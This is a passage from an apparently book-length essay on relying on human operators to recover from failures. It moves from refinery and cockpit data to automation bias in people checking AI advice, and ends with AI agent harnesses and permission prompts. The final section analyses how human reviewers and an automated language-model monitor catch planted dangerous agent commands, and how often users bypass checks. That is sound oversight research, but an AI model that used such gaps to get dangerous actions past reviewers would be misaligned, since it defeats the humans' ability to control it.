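Operators at BP's refinery in Texas City had far more time. While restarting a unit that separates petrol components on 23 March 2005, they pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid poured from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. It was also wrongly calibrated, so it showed the level slowly falling while the liquid climbed to 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The control-room display showed the flows into and out of the tower on separate screens and did not calculate how much liquid the tower held. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

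According to the THERP curve, operators would be very unlikely to fail to diagnose the problem within three hours. The curve does not apply here because the time should be counted from the first clear signal, and the operators never got one. They had also filled the tower higher than the start-up procedure allowed, but the investigators found that this was common on earlier start-ups.

Drawing on an independent panel's review, Leveson writes that safety at Texas City depended on operators acting correctly and in time, even though they had inadequate procedures and inaccurate information. The plant also lacked adequate automatic shutdowns and interlocks. A device that stopped the feed when the tower was too full would have needed its own working level sensor, because if it had relied on the faulty gauge, the pumps would have kept running.

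### What "not reliable" means

The rule against depending on operator recovery applies even when operators recover most of the time. An operator who succeeds in nine cases out of ten prevents many losses, but that doesn't justify leaving out an interlock or claiming a risk reduction factor of 100 that the company has never tested.

For an ordinary alarm, the evidence and the usual rules support counting operator recovery as a factor of ten at most. If the operator has too little time, no clear cue, or only information from the equipment that has failed, the prudent factor is one, meaning no credit. A designer can check how much a plant depends on recovery by setting the operator's failure probability to 1 and repeating the calculation. With the sticking valve, expected losses then rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. If the owners cannot accept that figure, they need to be very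 sure that the operator will respond correctly, or install another safeguard.

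## The case for operators as a source of safety

An analysis that sets the operator's failure probability to 1 leaves out what operators do on the many days when no alarm sounds. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues that this ordinary work does much to keep systems safe and that safety specialists have neglected it.

### What designs leave out

No designer foresees every condition in which people will use a machine, so actual work always differs from the work the designer imagined. People close the gap by adjusting how they work. They are often short of time or information, so their adjustments are approximate, and a few turn out badly. Hollnagel (2017) concludes that this variability explains both why everyday work is safe and why it sometimes goes wrong.

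In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker describe heart surgery teams whose new patient monitoring equipment did not, as delivered, let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and moved the readings into a window with a fixed scale. Staff called this the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time. An accident database would not record this work, and the manufacturer could easily have believed that the equipment was fine.

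Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems work largely because people compensate for flaws in the design, so trying to eliminate human variability would make matters worse. They add that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in a situation its writers never imagined. They illustrate their argument with examples but give no recovery rates.

What Hollnagel calls *Safety-I* tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, mainly by reacting to failures. His alternative, *Safety-II*, tries to make as many things as possible go right by studying how people succeed on ordinary days. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) warns that Safety-I will increasingly leave organisations unaware of how everyday actions achieve safety, but it recommends combining the two approaches and keeping most existing methods.

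### Successes that nobody counts

Accident statistics cannot show whether people are mainly a hazard or mainly a safeguard, because the "human errors" in incident reports are only the ones nobody caught in time. Woods and colleagues cite Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control complex plants, for this explanation.

Hollnagel (2017) gives the example of hospital blood samples, where about one tube in 2,000 contains the wrong patient's blood. One hospital could have this error rate because its staff mislabel one tube in 2,000 and never notice, and another because its staff mislabel one in 100 but catch 95% of their mistakes. Their incident records would look the same. But if managers removed the people who check the labels, nothing would change at the first hospital, while wrong tubes would become 20 times as common at the second.

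Braithwaite (2015) complains that authorities and regulators show little demand for studies of what works well. Commercial aviation is an exception.

### What observers saw in airline cockpits

In 1994, researchers at the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines began developing a way to observe crews from a spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights. They later began recording how crews dealt with trouble. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain the premise that crews make errors and meet problems every day, and what matters is how they manage them. Observers record *threats*, which are problems from outside the crew, such as storms, malfunctions and difficult instructions from air traffic control. They also record the crew's own *errors*, and any *undesired aircraft state*, such as a wrong altitude, that results from an error and clearly reduces the safety margin.

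Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, report on more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines.

| What observers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats | 4.2 per flight, about 19,000 in all |
| Threats that did not lead to a crew error | 90% |
| Crew errors | About 3 per flight, with none on 20% of flights |
| Errors that the crew missed or did not respond to | About 45% |
| Errors that led to another error | 6% |
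| Errors that led directly to an undesired aircraft state | 19% |

Crews clearly handle a great deal of trouble, but they did not catch all of the 75% of errors that had no further consequences. They responded to only 55% of errors, so at least 20% were harmless without any response. The share that crews both responded to and kept harmless must be between 30% and 55%. Some of the harmless errors that crews did not respond to were probably trivial, and crews may have left some alone because they expected to catch them later. The Flight Safety Foundation includes "luck" in its list of the defences that crews use.

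The share of errors with consequences also varied widely by type. Procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist item, made up half of all errors but slightly less than a quarter of those with consequences. Aircraft handling errors, such as selecting the wrong altitude or flying too fast, made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of those with consequences. So about 12% of procedural errors had consequences, compared with about 56% of handling errors. Part of this difference comes from how the terms are defined, since an aircraft flying too fast is already close to an undesired state.

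Crews managed their errors less well during descent, approach and landing, when they had the least time and height to spare. These phases accounted for about 40% of errors but 55% of those with consequences. By the same arithmetic, roughly a third of errors in these phases had consequences, compared with a fifth at other times.

Observation has its own weaknesses. Pilots may put on what Merritt and Klinect call an "angel performance" for the observer, so the method requires confidentiality and no penalties. Observers cannot record errors that both they and the crew miss, so the true share of undetected errors is probably higher than the recorded share. The counts also vary between airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that observers recorded threats on 73% of 132 IranAir flights, compared with 97% of flights in the larger collection. But it also reports errors on 94% of flights in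 what appears to be the same audit, compared with about 80% in the larger collection. The flying may have differed, or the observers may have judged it differently.

The most serious limit of these observations is that emergencies are rare. If one flight in a million ended in a fatal crash, the chance of finding a crash among 4,500 flights would be less than half a percent. The observations show how crews handle storms and mistyped altitudes, but they provide little evidence of how a crew would handle a false MCAS activation.

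The evidence is thinner for control rooms. Woods and colleagues describe a comparison of several studies of real and simulated nuclear emergencies, in which wrong diagnoses were corrected mainly by other crew members with a fresh point of view. They don't report how often crews corrected a wrong diagnosis. The supervisors in the Marshall pipeline rupture had no fresh point of view.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the cockpit data also show that flights with more deliberate rule-breaking had more mismanaged errors and more undesired aircraft states, although they faced about the same number of threats. This is only a correlation, and careless crews may both break more rules and handle errors worse. Still, it is hard to believe from these data that most everyday rule-breaking improves safety. They do not refute Hollnagel and Dekker's point about situations that rule-writers did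 not foresee, because they mostly concern everyday shortcuts.

### Leveson's reply

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects both Hollnagel's account of safety engineering and his remedy. She calls Safety-I a straw man, because engineers have long worked mainly to prevent hazards, and accident investigation is a small part of the job. She says engineers also don't regard people as a liability, and keep them in systems because people can vary what they do. Airlines, she writes, would love to replace expensive pilots.

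In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while releasing more toxic waste. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't show that studying normal work is useless.

Her stronger argument is that people can draw the wrong lesson from success: when they skip a step without harm, they conclude that it is unnecessary, until conditions change. In one hospital, a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery because patients in similar cases had never needed it, but this operation was new and the patient did need it. Everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the drug, and the usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it. The same thing happened three times before investigators traced the causes.

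Past success misled the nurse, as Leveson argues. But the handover was also part of normal work, and someone who had watched a few ordinary handovers might have noticed the gap before it harmed a patient. Leveson says she cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know. Continental Airlines, though, only realised that it had no clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing when observers audited its normal flights in 1996. It then trained its pilots in managing threats and errors, and the next audit, in 2000, found 70% fewer approaches that failed its stability criteria. That figure comes from the airline's own head of safety, and there was no comparison group.

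Leveson also argues that people can adapt only if the design lets them. They must be able to recognize a hazardous state, get accurate information in time to act, and have some action available that will help. In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The highly trained operators tried to respond, but they had lost their instruments and the power they needed.

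A blunter version of Leveson's position comes from the blog Surfing Complexity, whose author heard her speak at an MIT workshop. In his summary, if safety depends on people adapting, the engineers have not done their job of controlling hazards. Leveson's papers are more moderate. She wants people in systems to deal with unexpected events, and she accepts that there will always be limits to designed-in resilience. The blunt version goes too far, since engineers cannot design a control for a hazard that nobody has imagined, but it holds up well for hazards they can foresee.

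### Often, dependably, and by design

Much of this dispute runs three different claims together.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Operators often recover | Observation of normal work that counts every error | Good support for airline crews |
| Operators recover dependably in serious emergencies | Surprise drills, and records of all emergencies, including those that ended well | Little direct evidence, and several warning signs |
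| A design may rely on recovery | The failure rate the design can tolerate, and proof that operators have the information, time and controls they need | Varies from one design to another |

Operators can recover from most problems and still be unreliable when the danger is greatest. Suppose a crew faces 1,000 problems a year and handles 95% of the 999 routine ones, but has only an even chance of handling the one that could kill people. Its overall success rate is still about 95%, and watching it for a year would reveal almost nothing about its chance of handling that one problem.

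Even operators who recover dependably may not be reliable enough for a particular design. A crew that succeeds 99 times in 100 might be adequate protection against a minor spill, but Boeing's classification of MCAS allowed only about one failure in 10,000.

Hollnagel's examples mainly support the claim that operators often recover, while Leveson mainly argues that a design should not rely on it. Both can be right, because a designer can reasonably give operators no credit in a risk calculation and still be wrong to assume that removing them would do no harm. Operators may be catching errors that nobody has recorded, like the staff at the second hospital. Before automating a job, it makes sense to watch people do it and count the errors they catch.

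### Errors that people can see and undo

Rasmussen's proposed design aim of an *error-tolerant* system suits both sides. In such a system, people can see the effects of an error and reverse them before harm results. Woods and colleagues call the time available for this the *recovery interval*.

The calculation for the tank that always bursts after ten minutes also shows how these two properties combine. If people notice and correct an error at an average rate *r*, and it stays reversible for a time *T*, the chance that they fail to correct it in time is

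e^(−rT).

If operators take five minutes on average to correct an error that stays reversible for ten, they fail about 13.5% of the time. Doubling the reversible interval to 20 minutes cuts this to 1.8%, as does a clearer display that halves the average correction time. Recovery always fails if the error is invisible, which makes the correction rate *r* zero, or irreversible, which makes the available time *T* zero. The model is too optimistic when operators are fixated on a wrong diagnosis.

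Woods and colleagues describe a device that lacked this tolerance, an automatic controller for intravenous infusions during heart surgery. One of its eleven set-up steps had no visible connection to how the device worked, and the instructions for it were on a single page of a 40-page manual. Staff often forgot the step, even after its omission had contributed to an incident. The device gave no sign of the omission, and staff could check for it only by taking the assembly apart.

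A designer could keep the controller from starting until someone has completed the step, and add a light that shows whether it's done. For a similar hazard, wrongly connected hospital tubes, Leveson says the safest solution is usually to both prevent the mistake and provide a way to reverse it in time.

Fault tolerance can also hide problems from operators, as when the autopilot on the flight from Taipei masked the failing engine. A system that compensates for a fault should therefore show its operators that it is doing so and how much capacity it has left.

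Rasmussen also wanted operators to be able to explore how a system behaves. They can do this safely only where their mistakes are visible and reversible, so the features that help them recover also let them practise. Designers can then more easily give operators real work, as Bainbridge recommended, while interlocks keep the system out of hazardous states.

Active work also keeps operators informed about the current situation. Some airline crews brief a second runway before landing so that they have already thought through the switch if air traffic control changes the runway late. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states. But the same observers recorded the errors and gave the ratings, so a bad flight may have lowered a crew's rating.

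Designers can find the gaps people are filling by asking them. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking about "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make a system work. The heart surgery teams might have answered that they rebuilt the same screen before every operation, and a designer could then have let them save it.

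## People checking the recommendations of AI systems

AI systems now give advice in medicine, public administration and hiring, while a person makes the decision. That person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, which is a form of operator recovery. The surgical staff who rebuilt their monitoring screen before each operation could see when the screen was wrong, but to a radiologist, an AI system's wrong reading of a mammogram looks just like a right one.

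### Why advice is hard to check

A stuck valve changes something in the plant that a good instrument can show, but an AI system that gives bad advice is usually running normally, so there is no fault to find. The right answer may also stay unknown. A missed cancer may come to light within a year or two, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Checking a recommendation can take as much work as doing the task without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that a doctor can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on a scan, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that some systems rely on image patterns that people cannot see.

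Seeing an AI system's recommendation also influences the judgement of the person meant to check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer working alone is wrong in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. But if the reviewer saw the recommendations first and accepted 60% of the wrong ones, they would accept a wrong recommendation in 3% of cases, six times as many.

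### Earlier experiments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with an aid caught only 59% of the events that it failed to announce.

Sánchez describes a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

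| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No patients were at stake in the experiment, and the AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The results show that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

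Whether such advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let *G* be the gain in accuracy from right advice, *L* the loss from wrong advice, and *w* the share of advice that is wrong. Advice raises average accuracy only when

w < G / (G + L).

For the very experienced radiologists, *G* + *L* was 36.8 percentage points. If they would have scored 77% without advice (a figure invented for illustration), *G* would be 5.3 points. The advice would then help only if it were wrong in fewer than about one case in seven.

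Some of this effect is not specific to AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a paper on AI agents that read scans, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy regardless of its label.

Studies in public administration have been more reassuring. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an American child welfare office where staff had been shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, probably because they had other information about each family. In Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, participants gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's.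 In one experiment, though, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype.

### Recent experiments

A 2025 trial tested whether training protects doctors from errors in AI recommendations. The 44 participants were recruited in Pakistan and had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

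In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. All the doctors had been trained in AI, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

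Results were more favourable in a trial where pathologists diagnosed the same lung material with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 were right where the pathologist had been wrong unaided, and only 32 were wrong where the pathologist had been right unaided.

When the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 cases. This count overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. But the published counts imply that pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they abandoned at least 31% of their correct diagnoses (12 of 39) after seeing the wrong advice.

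In another pathology experiment, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's figure and could revise their estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the revisions crossed an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, but this includes cases where the AI's advice was correct, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

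Biased hiring may involve no single decision that anyone could call wrong, because each choice between two equally good applicants is defensible and the bias appears only across many choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reports that participants with severely biased AI followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

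In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public identifying aircraft followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

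Specialists can also catch many errors in their own field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, heart specialists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. They identified most of the fabrications when they used the model, and made fewer errors overall with it than without it. The 6.5% includes only fabrications the specialists noticed, so the true figure may be higher.

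The kind of participant may explain part of the disagreement among studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger when paid online volunteers made judgments in which they had no stake. The Pakistani trial shows that experts can also show this bias, but it would be wrong to apply the radiologists' 2023 results to every profession.

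### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Catching an AI system's mistakes requires the skill to do the task without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested whether that skill lasts in a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

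The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before exposure to AI and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* quotes the researchers' conclusion that continuous exposure "might reduce" unaided detection.

Caution is right, because the endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI. Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may explain the drop.

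A Norwegian trial did not find the decline seen in Poland. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The range of effects compatible with this result does not include a fall in the odds of finding one as large as the fall in Poland.

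The two studies measured different things, though, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists had also gained nothing from AI, so they had little reason to rely on it, and the Norwegian study's measure excluded the smallest growths, where AI often helps most.

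*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, calls the study's results reassuring because unaided detection did not decline. But the study lasted three years, and endoscopists might have improved over that time anyway. The evidence gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI erodes skill.

### Green's argument and the reply

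Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence shows that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. A promise of human oversight nevertheless makes a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have to reject.
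4. When harm follows, the blame falls on the front-line worker and not on those who bought or built the system.

According to Htin, people blame social workers for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow a discriminatory score.

The failure of the Epic Sepsis Model supports Green's concern about what individual reviewers can notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that an independent check at one hospital network found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see one patient at a time, so none of them could work out these rates.

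The reply to Green is that organisations can design and test oversight. Htin wants the law to treat an organisation as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the work around human abilities, or without training that person on the system's failures. This is fairly close to the position of Green, who would let an agency use an algorithm only after the agency had shown that the algorithm was appropriate and that evidence supported the proposed oversight, with public review of both.

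An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping known wrong recommendations into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 60 of 100, the organisation can be fairly confident that the true catch rate is between 50% and 70%. The test needs a safeguard that stops planted errors from taking effect if reviewers accept them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which tends to make reviewers more alert, so the measured rate may be too high.

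Green's second step is too strong as a general claim, given the results in cardiology and child welfare, but his third step still holds wherever nobody has run such a test.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and medical devices. Article 14 puts the main duty on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, specify measures for the organisation using it to take, or both.

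The people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

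When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

Htin objects that such laws require oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. That is partly unfair to Article 14, which makes the designer responsible for the interface, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI and still did worse with flawed advice. Stopping an AI adviser leads to a safe state only if the person can do the job without it.

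These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. The rules will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### Applying the rule to advice

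When an AI system gives advice, the unsafe state is one where a person is about to act on a wrong recommendation. An organisation can make that state harder to enter by having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Htin gives the example of a judge who writes down reasons before seeing a risk score and must then reconcile the two if they differ.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind in 2021, including making people decide first or wait for the advice. Participants accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw it immediately with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who record a judgement first can still be misled, as the 38 spoiled assessments in *Stuck on Suggestions* show, but the record lets an organisation count how often advice helped and how often it misled.

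In a stricter method, the first person judges without seeing the AI's advice, and if the two disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice and favours combining independent judgements. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The combined answer is then right about 91% of the time, and a second person is needed in 29% of cases. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks it.

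A system can also abstain when its evidence is weak, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026). In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues used past mammograms to test a related method, in which software decides whether to rely on the AI or on clinicians. The method cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, though the team did not use it on patients. Abstention leaves people with the harder cases. The system must also show clearly that it has abstained, or a reviewer may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

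Another option is to warn people about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw the model's general accuracy, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models had a good chance of spotting the errors because the researchers had planted them, but the light could be green if all the models shared a mistake.

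Explaining the AI's reasoning is a less dependable way to reduce automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Rejecting an AI's advice should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. If an organisation demands this only from people who disagree with the AI, it will discourage disagreement. Demanding it for every decision is fairer but slower. Although stopping a machine should be easier than letting it run, rejecting advice should not be easier than accepting it, because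 rejecting a correct cancer warning can kill someone.

The last measure is to limit the damage from accepting wrong advice. A benefits office could write to claimants before stopping their payments, so that someone who knows the facts can object. The expected harm is the share of advice that is wrong, times the share of that wrong advice that people accept, times the harm from each acceptance. Halving the harm from each acceptance therefore reduces expected harm as much as halving the acceptance rate, and it works even if the reviewer notices nothing. However, some overpayments would continue for longer. None of the trials above tested such a limit.

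### AI as a second checker of people

The roles can also be reversed, with a person doing the work and the AI looking for mistakes. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system too unreliable to work alone can still be useful in this role. If a laboratory worker spots 80% of hazards and an AI system independently spots 70%, together they miss 6%. If the worker is tired and spots 50%, the two together miss 15%.

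These figures assume that the person and the AI make independent errors and that people act on every correct warning. The first assumption can be far from true, as the lung pathology results show. Pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all cases, but in at least 68% of the cases the AI got wrong. The two were therefore wrong together about four times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

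The order in which the person and the AI assess a case also matters. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. If the AI misses 30% of cancers and readers act on all its correct prompts, about 18% of cancers go undetected when the prompts are visible from the start (0.3 × 0.61). The figure could fall to about 9% (0.3 × 0.29) if readers first record what they see unaided and the AI then adds its prompts. The study was small, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

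Radpour regards false alarms as minor compared with missed hazards. That is true of a single alarm, but staff who receive about seven false sepsis alerts for every real one may start to ignore them all.

The best evidence that AI can share checking work with people comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide which scans needed two readers. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily.

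## AI agents: permissions, isolation and undo

An AI agent carries out actions itself, whereas a radiologist who distrusts an AI system's reading can ignore it before anyone acts on it. If an agent is about to delete the wrong file, a person has to step in before the command runs or have a way to reverse the deletion afterwards.

### How text becomes action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) use the word *harness* for the software around the model, which turns that text into action. The harness runs a loop, roughly as follows:

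1. It gives the model the user's goal, a list of tools and the results so far.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example the name of a database tool and a command for it.
3. The harness checks the request against its permissions and may show a person an approval prompt.
4. If the request passes, the harness runs the command with whatever passwords and access keys it holds.
5. It adds the result to the model's text, and the loop starts again.

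A model can delete something only through a harness that has a key permitting the deletion. Two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks if one can only read a single folder and the other has an administrator's password. Zhu and Cai argue that a narrow coding agent, whose changes people can test and compare with the previous version, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates an account by looking at the screen.

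The number of steps makes an agent's work hard to review. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a careful check of each takes 30 seconds. If the agent waits for every approval, an hour's work takes 160 minutes, 100 of them spent on review. An action can also be impossible to judge without knowing what came before it. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent successfully copied it 12 steps earlier, but may destroy the only copy if that step failed.

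### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product, Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%.

These rates alone don't show that anyone is careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, although some may just want a different plan.

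An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, a separate language model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's published totals imply the following split.

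| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to a designer who wants a person as a second safeguard. The automated check missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of them. If their errors had been independent of the check's, testers would have caught about 16. Adding a tester to the automated check would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11% to 10.4%.

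These testers failed 86% of the time, far above the 10% failure rate that a fuel depot may normally assume for an operator. They also got worse over the session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Programmers working on their own files might catch more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, because they have more to lose and know better what a command will do. But they might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. The company also used the study to justify a product change, which is a reason for an outside team to repeat it.

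Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. The Therac-25's operators had a similar reason to like the shortcut that let them confirm copied values with the return key.

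### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Agents need supervision while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand and a check of the finished work misses errors.
2. Supervision takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task.
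3. Extended use of AI systems weakens all of these.
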